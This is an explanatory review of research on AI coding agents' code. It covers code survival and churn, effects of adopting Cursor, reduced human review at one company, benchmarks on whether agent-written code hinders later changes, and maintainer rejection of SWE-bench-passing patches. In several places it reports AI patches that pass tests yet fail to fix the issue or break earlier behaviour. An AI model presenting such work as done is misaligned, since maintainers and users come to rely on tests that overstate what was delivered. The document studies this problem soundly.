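GitClear's churn figures suggested that developers might be merging AI-written code quickly and replacing it soon afterwards. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested this on 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They followed each line from the merge until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which was at least five months after every merge.

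The result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment, among lines not yet modified. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For all agents together it was 0.83, so agent code lasted longer than human code in the same projects. The ratio was 0.76 for assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, it was 0.95, which is not a reliable difference.

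These results depend on giving every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues show why this matters with an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. Developers have then modified 91% of the added lines, but those lines come from only 1% of the pull requests.

Weighting also reverses the comparison in the real data. With equal weight for each pull request, developers modified 38.0% of Devin's code and 34.5% of human code. With equal weight for each line, the figures were 23.6% and 30.1%, which makes Devin's code look more durable than human code instead of less. A single pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines.

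Studies disagree on whether code written by AI agents lasts as long as human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite one study in which human lines lasted longer than those of every agent, another that found no significant difference, and a third in which some agents' code changed less often than human code. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement, they ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data, varying such things as how they tracked lines and what they counted as a modification.

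Whether developers appeared to modify Devin's code sooner depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated each line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis that compared code across projects showed that they did. But lines are not independent, because one commit that reformats a project can change thousands of them at once. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. None of the versions that compared code within the same project showed a difference.

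The result for supervised assistants depended less on the measurement method. Their code appeared shorter-lived than human code only when the researchers tracked it by line number and counted blocks instead of lines. Tracking by line number is crude because inserting a line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it.

When classified by simple keyword rules, developers' reasons for changing code appeared to differ between Devin's code and human code, but human labels did not confirm this difference. An earlier version of such a rule could match "auth", a word associated with security, inside "Co-authored-by".

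### What changed after projects adopted Cursor?

Looking only at AI-written lines misses effects on the rest of a project. A team that produces code faster may have less time to review it or to tidy older code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study identified 806 open-source projects with Cursor configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor files.

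Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose warnings rise by 40% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 10% in similar projects over the same months. The extra rise is the estimated effect of Cursor, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%, not significant |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
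| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

Larger codebases have more warnings and total complexity. In a second model, which also tracked how each project's size, output and quality changed together, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. He et al. conclude that much of the extra technical debt comes from producing code faster, though code written with Cursor also seems to be somewhat more complex in itself.

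Projects with more warnings or greater complexity added fewer lines in later months, which might explain why the gain in speed faded. But the researchers estimate that warnings or complexity would have to rise several-fold to cancel the gain, far more than either did. They suspect that some developers grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

We can't tell from the study who kept using Cursor, because a configuration file shows only that somebody tried it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor configuration files also wrote most of the code, which is evidence that Cursor caused them. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, and the data end in August 2025, so the results may not apply to larger teams using newer agents.

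### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger organisation over a later period. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

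The average developer's monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers didn't raise their output by splitting work into smaller pieces. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

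In this study, the revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. It fell even though the number of reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, because the number of all pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8. With the same growth, a team that had 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests (2.0%) would have 28 among 1,800 (1.6%).

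In the study, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the goal was announced. This figure measures how often developers used AI-labelled pull requests to undo earlier work, not how often they had to undo AI-authored work.

In the study by He and colleagues, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for those that added features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in new AI-written code. They also classified pull requests partly by title. AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the growth may come from fixes being easier to recognise. In the two weeks after opening an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

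Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers interpret the stable revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out defects or added maintenance work that the revert rate doesn't reflect.

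### Why churn can rise without worse code

Churn depends on when developers commit their work. If a developer writes 100 lines, rewrites 20 of them the next day and then commits the result, churn is zero because the first draft never reached the repository. If the developer commits the first draft and makes the same changes the next day, churn is 20%, even though the finished code is identical.

In GitClear's data, commits per committer rose by 57% between 2020 and 2023, while churn rose by 66%. More frequent commits could therefore explain part of the increase in churn, although these totals aren't enough to determine how much. AI use may lead developers to commit more often if they save a checkpoint each time an agent finishes a step.

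Writing code faster also changes which code is worth keeping. A developer who spends a day writing a prototype has a reason to keep adapting it even if the design is poor. When an agent can write one in minutes, the developer can try three designs, push them for colleagues to see and delete two. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that such exploratory code may be useful even if it is very short-lived. A churn measure would count the two deleted designs as waste.

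Cleaning up code also adds to churn. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a Claude-authored commit that added an unused variable to Stirling-PDF, a PDF editor. A maintainer removed the variable the next day. The removal counts as churn, but leaving the variable in place would have been worse for the project.

### Why a low revert rate can hide poor code

To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Sloppy code often goes unnoticed. A duplicated function works and an unused helper does nothing, so users have no reason to complain about either. Reviewers might notice them, but not if they approve the pull request without reading it closely.

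Even when somebody finds a serious problem, reverting the change may not be practical. Once other developers have built on it, undoing it can break their work, so they usually write a fix instead, which appears in the history as an ordinary pull request. Revert counts also miss code whose only harm is that the next feature takes two days instead of one. Measuring that delay requires watching developers or agents make the next change, as in the experiments in the next section.

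Tracking individual issues gives a better idea of what developers leave unfixed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI commits were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all. However, the two age groups contain different projects, and the tool was wrong about whether an issue had survived in about 15% of a checked sample.

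One of the surviving issues is in a search tool that Devin edited in December 2024. The code requests data from another server without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never responds. Nobody has changed that line, so it hasn't counted toward churn or the revert rate.

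## Does agent-written code make the next change harder?

Agents succeed less often on a new task when they build on agent-written code than when they build on human code, but messy code may not be the main reason. Two studies from 2026 gave the same agent the same task with each kind of code, and both found that its success rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower overall with agent-written code. In one study, the gap disappeared when the agent-written code passed all the earlier tests, but in the other it remained even though all the agent-written code passed its tests. A randomised trial with human programmers found no reliable difference, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one, and it used code written with 2024 AI assistants.

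The most direct way to measure maintainability is to compare how often the same agent succeeds at the same task, with the same hidden tests, when it starts from two different versions of the code. Any consistent difference in success then has to come from the starting code. SlopCodeBench does not include this comparison.

Suppose an issue asks for `mean` to accept an optional list of weights. An agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts when it starts from the clean version and in 70 of 100 when it starts from the sloppy version. The sloppy version lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, regardless of its complexity score.

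### CodeThread: rewriting functions that people wrote

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from existing benchmarks. Its method, CodeThread, deletes the bodies of certain functions in a benchmark task's project, keeping only each function's name and parameters. A language model that can see the original code describes what is missing, including edge cases and implementation steps. An agent writes new bodies from this description. The same model then attempts the original benchmark task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the developers' own.

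The rewritten functions must pass every test that the original code passed, which excludes visibly broken code. They must also fail every test for the later task, which excludes rewrites that already solve it.

The researchers started with 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages and ran four models. The main comparison includes only the tasks where all four models' rewrites met both conditions. The table shows the change in each model's success rate, in percentage points, when it built on its own code instead of human code. The bottom row and most of the task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

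| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Several of these figures rest on very few tasks. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench is one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points there is two. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is also a single task. GLM 4.7's drop of 13.1 points is more reliable because it represents 34 tasks. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks from its own code as from human code, so the average loss of 5.5 points comes entirely from the other three models.

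The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. The order of the last two depends on GLM 4.7, which lost more than 15 points on both refactoring and features. Without it, the average drops are about 5.7 points for refactoring, 4.1 for bug fixes and 3.2 for new features.

To find out what went wrong, Patel and colleagues examined the 454 cases, across all models and tasks, in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. The attempt that started from human code succeeded in 292 of them, and the attempt that started from agent code succeeded in 162. The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code was a change in how it validated input or handled errors.

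In a Go project, for example, the developers' function recorded the time of the latest heartbeat, a signal that a program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing the time. The existing tests still passed, but the later task needed the stored time, which was empty. In a TypeScript project, the agent's version disabled a menu option that should have opened a dialog box, and nine of the later tests failed. The sloppy `mean`, which mishandles tuples, has the same kind of fault.

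### SWE-Maintain: building on real earlier changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of changes from real projects instead of rewritten functions. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode contains three changes in the order developers made them, often with other commits in between.

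An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Each attempt is a new session, and the agent never sees the hidden tests. The researchers checked that the developers' patches pass all the earlier tests at every step, except where a later change deliberately redefines the behaviour. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's work caused the failure.

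Unlike CodeThread, SWE-Maintain keeps unsuccessful work. If an agent fails the first task, it has to build the second on whatever code it left behind, as it would in a project where nobody noticed the failure.

The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. In the table, "new task" covers only the tests for the current change, and "all tests" also requires the earlier tests to pass. Brackets show 95% intervals.

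| Agent-written starting code | Pairs | New task: change in points | All tests: human start | All tests: agent start | All tests: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
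| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The new-task score fell for all ten combinations of system and model. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

About two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. Much of the 14-point loss was therefore almost unavoidable, because an agent could get a full score on such code only by fixing a fault it wasn't told about. But inherited faults also lowered scores on the new task itself by 7.6 points.

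An example from `python-unidiff`, a library that reads patches, shows how this happens. Claude Code, running DeepSeek, had to add a function that accepts a patch as text. It used `splitlines()`, which removes the line break at the end of each line. The rest of the library needs those line breaks, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let the main constructor accept text too. The agent found its earlier function, copied the method and failed again. When it started the second task from the developers' version of the function instead, which wraps the text so that it can be read like an open file, it copied that method and succeeded.

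Not every inherited failure was a bug of this kind. In 28% of cases, the agent hadn't produced a valid change. In another 26%, the tests failed because an expected name was missing or a function had the wrong parameters. Some of those agents may have written sensible code under a different name, since the median instruction was only 24 words long. But agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task when the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers, so the loss doesn't depend on such mismatches.

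The disadvantage disappeared once the starting code passed the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind broken behaviour, not code that is harder to maintain. This agrees with the BOBA study's finding about verified agent code.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

CodeThread found a loss of 5.5 points using only starting code that passed its tests. SWE-Maintain's headline loss was similar, at 5.6 points, but this is a coincidence because most of its starting code was broken. On code comparable to CodeThread's, SWE-Maintain found a gain of 2.7 points, though the true effect may well be zero.

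Part of the gap probably comes from faults that CodeThread's filter missed. An established function may handle dozens of unusual inputs, and a project's tests rarely cover them all. The agent has to reconstruct this behaviour from another model's description. If the description leaves out an input check, the agent may have no way of knowing about it, and the rewritten function can pass every existing test without it.

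Patel and colleagues used a model to trace failures to such differences. In 292 cases, only the human start succeeded, and the model linked 54 of these to a change in the rewritten code's behaviour. Without those 54, the loss across the roughly 2,560 pairs would shrink from 5.1 points to about 3.0. By this rough estimate, hidden faults explain less than half of the loss, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

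The filters also bias the results in different directions. CodeThread excludes rewrites that already pass any test for the later task, so it may remove some cases where the agent's code was better than the original. Patel and colleagues write that their filter kept a large majority of tasks, but their counts for SWE-bench Verified show only 186 to 233 of 441 remaining, depending on the model. SWE-Maintain removed only 10 pairs because the next task was already solved, and removing them hardly changed the result.

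SWE-Maintain's selection may instead favour the agent, because it keeps the episodes in which the agent's own earlier work went well. The gain of 2.7 points comes from agents breaking earlier tests less often when they started from their own code, though they also solved slightly fewer new tasks. On the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a loss of 3 points. The two studies' results therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

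Patch size may matter too. In SWE-Maintain, the median developer patch changed 17 lines in one file. If an agent's patch is about that size, nearly all of the code is the same in both starting points, so a bad design can have little effect on the next change. CodeThread found a larger loss on SWE-bench Pro (6.8 points), where the later task involved 5.2 files on average, than on SWE-bench Verified (3.8 points), where it involved 1.2. But the Verified tasks are about as small as SWE-Maintain's, so size alone doesn't explain why CodeThread found a loss and SWE-Maintain didn't.

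The two studies have no models in common, and differences between models could explain the whole disagreement. The four models in CodeThread ranged from no loss to a loss of 9.6 points, a wider spread than the 8.2-point gap between the two studies' results. Running the same models on both benchmarks would be the simplest way to test this.

Both studies ran each attempt only once, so chance decided many individual pairs. But chance should affect both starting points equally, and it is very unlikely to produce a split as lopsided as 292 to 162. Pan and colleagues, unlike CodeThread, also checked for chance directly by comparing scores on the first change of each episode, where the two starting points are identical. The runs labelled as agent history scored 1.8 points higher on that change.

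Models may also remember the developers' code from training. A remembered fix will fit the original functions better than rewritten versions, which would make human code look easier to extend. Pan and colleagues argue that this advantage should have appeared in their results for code that passed its tests, and it didn't. The advantage could be stronger in CodeThread, because one of its sources, SWE-bench Verified, has the training-data problem that OpenAI reported.

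Pan and colleagues' own cases show that code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. In the `parse-crontab` library, an agent had to make the code work in Python 3, which no longer has the old `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement that the whole module could use, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But code added later relied on the module-wide definition, and when the agent returned for a third task, 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` didn't exist. This is technical debt in the ordinary sense, although it was evidently too rare in these episodes to affect the average.

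### SWE-CI: later test success as a score

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures maintainability over much longer stretches of development. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent has to take a Python project from an old version to a newer one. The two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart on average.

The work proceeds in up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studies the tests that don't yet pass and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then measures progress, *a*, as the share of the missing tests that now pass:

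```text
a = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start)
    / (tests passed by the newer version − tests passed at the start)

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)
```

If the agent breaks so many tests that fewer pass than at the start, *a* is negative, and the loss is divided by the number that passed at the start. The weight γ is normally at least 1, and a larger value makes later rounds count for more. Here are two invented agents over three rounds:

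| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The agents score almost the same when all rounds are weighted equally, but agent B scores clearly higher when later rounds count for more. Chen and colleagues interpret success in later rounds as evidence that earlier decisions left the code easy to change.

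The score can't establish this, because SWE-CI doesn't run the same agent from a second starting point. Agent B may have written better code in round 1, or it may work more slowly and make fewer mistakes. A model that is good at solving programming problems will get a high EvoScore even if its code is unpleasant to work with. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would need to stop halfway, substitute human code that passes the same tests, and see whether the agent does better.

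SWE-CI is more informative about regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, close to the 10 expected by chance. The frequent regressions support Pan and colleagues' concern about broken behaviour, but they aren't evidence that the code was becoming harder to change.

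### Do static metrics predict later difficulty?

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' finished code with the developers'. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that mostly checks coding conventions, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The agents' patches were smaller, and the researchers suggest that the developers used their extra lines for better structure. The developers' patches may also be larger because their 71 commits included work that the tests don't cover, such as documentation, which the agents had no reason to do.

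Such scores matter only if they predict trouble later. Patel and colleagues tested this with a regression on 405 of the cases in which only one attempt succeeded. An odds ratio above 1 means that a property made the human start more likely to be the successful one. A ratio of 1.83 would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten code validates input or handles errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
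| Later patch adds more lines on the agent-written code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solve the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the rewritten code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity in the rewritten code | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume in the rewritten code | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| More logical lines in the rewritten code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

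None of the four static metrics of the rewritten code predicted which starting point would lead to success. The only length measure that did was the length of the later patch, which couldn't have served as a warning because it wasn't known until the patch was written. The patch may also have been long because the agent was already struggling.

A language model labelled the changes in input and error handling. An auditor checked 50 of its labels and found 48 correct on this distinction. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

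Complexity could still be harmful, because the interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from a near-halving of the odds to a 61% increase. The model as a whole also explained very little of the outcome, and much of the rest may be luck. If the 162 successes from agent code alone were all lucky, there should be roughly as many lucky successes on the other side, and no metric could predict any of those.

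Pan and colleagues measured six properties of code that had passed its tests, including patch size and cognitive complexity. None predicted when an agent would fail the next task starting from its own code but succeed starting from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Agents were more likely to succeed only when starting from their own code if their earlier change was less complex or had touched functions that the next task needed to modify.

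*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares clean and messy versions of the same six projects to isolate the effect of messiness. For three projects, an agent created the messy version from clean code by copying logic, adding dead code and merging helper functions into their callers. For the other three, an agent created the clean version by cleaning up messy code. Both versions had the same tests, apart from small adjustments where refactoring required them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 new tasks ten times per version, for a total of 660 runs.

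The clean versions didn't improve the share of hidden tests that passed, but the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on them and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The researchers interpret those returns as a sign that the agent was uncertain about an earlier edit.

The savings may be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers designed most of the tasks to lead the agent through the parts of the code that differed most. In the three projects that an agent had cleaned up, cognitive complexity per line fell by only about 5% to 10%, so those pairs mainly test the effect of other rule violations. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis tool that defined "clean", but their finding that cleanliness didn't affect success does little to promote the tool.

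Code quality may matter more for weaker models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues had several models reorganise 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions without changing the programs' behaviour. The researchers rated each program with CodeHealth, which runs from 1 to 10 and falls when a tool finds problems such as deep nesting. Medium-sized models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that scored 9 or more than programs that scored lower. The difference wasn't statistically significant for Claude Code, though it worked on only 1,000 of the programs.

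The researchers limited the programs to between 60 and 120 lines, so length explains little of the result. The difficulty of the original problems could explain more, since harder problems may need more deeply nested code and also be easier to get wrong. Several of the researchers work at CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint. That result and these studies suggest that static metrics don't predict well whether a strong agent will succeed. They may better predict how much the work will cost.

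### When people make the next change

CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and SWE-CI all use agents as the next maintainer. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agent-written code, but they would have needed to recruit many developers.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier generation of tools with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment ran in two phases from October 2024 to January 2025. In the first phase, developers added a new feature to a small Java web application and submitted 76 solutions. They wrote 39 with an AI assistant, most often GitHub Copilot, and 37 without one.

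In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI help. Random assignment prevented the stronger programmers from choosing the cleaner code.

| Outcome of the second phase | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth of the final code | 8.49 | 8.44 |
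| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the 37-minute gap runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A second analysis, which accounted for the first developer's skill and experience with AI, estimated that code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend. That estimate was also highly uncertain, and when the researchers started from more pessimistic assumptions, an increase in time became more likely than a decrease.

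The trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized difference reliably. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

Completion time was also a noisy measure. About half of all participants took breaks, and most of those estimated their working time afterwards. Others spent hours setting up Java or improving code the task didn't require them to touch. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of them give up, the completion times wouldn't reflect it.

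The two groups may have changed the code's structure differently. People who inherited AI-assisted code were more likely than the other group to make an already complex method worse (55% against 31%), often by adding another condition to the same search function. They were also more likely to remove such a problem completely (20% against 9%), and overall code quality was about the same in both groups.

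The groups in the first phase also differed in more than whether they used AI. The researchers assigned AI only to people who already liked working with it, and that group contained more Java beginners. Random assignment in the second phase can't remove these differences between the people who wrote the starting code.

The trial is good evidence that code people wrote with the AI assistants of 2024 and checked themselves is not much harder to maintain than code written without them. It is much weaker evidence about today's agents, because none of the first-phase participants handed the whole task to an autonomous agent and the application had only about 2,500 lines of code.

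### Costs that remain unmeasured

None of these experiments measures how long people take to change code that an agent wrote on its own. That is a serious omission. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed agent-generated files in real projects and found that people did about 83% of the later maintenance. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, but a person may need an hour to be sure of what it does. Results from agents could therefore underestimate how much long functions and scattered copies of code slow people down.

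The experiments also don't measure how being unfamiliar with the code affects later changes. A developer who writes a function usually remembers why it works that way, but one who approves an agent's version may not. Borg and colleagues call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt" and warn that it could build up even if the code itself is fine. Their trial couldn't detect it because everyone in the second phase was new to the application. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same team for months and compare how well its members fix problems in code they wrote and code they only approved.

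Another gap is how much extra work a larger volume of code creates. In the first phase of the trial, four people using AI added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The longest solution had one of the highest CodeHealth scores. The score is an average across files, so it doesn't count the extra code that somebody has to search, test and update.

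These tests also mostly leave out large design decisions. CodeThread keeps the developers' function signatures, and SWE-Maintain stops after three mostly small changes. Neither can show what happens when an agent chooses the wrong database structure and a team has to work with it for two years, or when people and several different agents take turns on the same code.

Records from real projects cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. In the study of agent-generated files, developers changed those files less often than human-written ones and made smaller changes. The code may have been stable, but the researchers couldn't rule out that few people used it or that developers found it too hard to understand.

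## Would maintainers merge AI patches that pass the tests?

Maintainers would often reject them. In the most careful study so far, maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, compared with 68% of human patches that the same projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI patches were sloppy, and others did not work. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones.

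### A first test on 18 issues

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, first examined the question in August 2025. Its *Research Update* tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average.

The agent's work passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, one per issue, and judged that none could be merged as submitted. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch acceptable. For the four patches that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took.

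| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Many were omissions that a reminder might have prevented, but some of the code was sloppy. One task asked for a function that slices text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. The agent set `count` to the number of breaks between characters plus one, then checked whether `count` was zero, which it could never be. It also wrote its own helper to find the breaks, whereas the developer called a function that counts the characters.

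Four passing patches are too few for a reliable percentage, and both projects have unusually strict standards. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who knew that an agent had written the code.

### Asking the maintainers

A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with the last two problems. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

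The main analysis used the 265 patches that passed the tests. It counted patches that failed as rejected, without a review. To check that assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches, and found only one issue out of 27 where a good patch had failed the tests.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and knowing might well have changed their decisions. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust an AI-written pull request less than a human one. A maintainer could still have recognised a patch that the project had merged, or guessed from a patch's style that a model had written it.

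Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR removed stray debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the most common faults in 2025. But the maintainers worked without the automatic tests and style checks that their projects normally run on a pull request. METR told them only that the patches had passed a set of tests.

To find out how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's result by that figure:

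```text
normalised score = share of issues with an accepted patch / 0.68
```

A model with a raw score of 34% gets a normalised score of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human patches. Test scores don't need this correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the models' test pass rates were 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) higher than their normalised maintainer acceptance rates, and 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates without normalisation. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted a patch on about 23%, or 34% after normalisation. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the patches that passed (23/58). That is a little under 60% of the human rate, which fits METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

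METR also expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. These estimates are rougher than the percentages because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

### What the maintainers objected to

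For each rejection, the maintainers chose one main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. Only the first is sloppiness, so the 24-point gap also includes patches that were wrong, which better tests could have caught.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus passed more often still, but acceptance hardly rose because maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models, which fits its high over-editing score in Zhu and colleagues' study.

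METR's definition of poor quality includes ignoring a project's standards, and a reviewer may need to know code outside the patch to notice this. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, the reviewer of a documentation change pointed to a function in another file that was more commonly used for the job. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Reviews of human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern.

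### Is the gap growing?

The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error is 5.5 and the result depends on which projects and models are included. The table gives normalised figures, with standard errors in brackets.

| Project | Reviewers | Gap in points | Yearly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
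| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |
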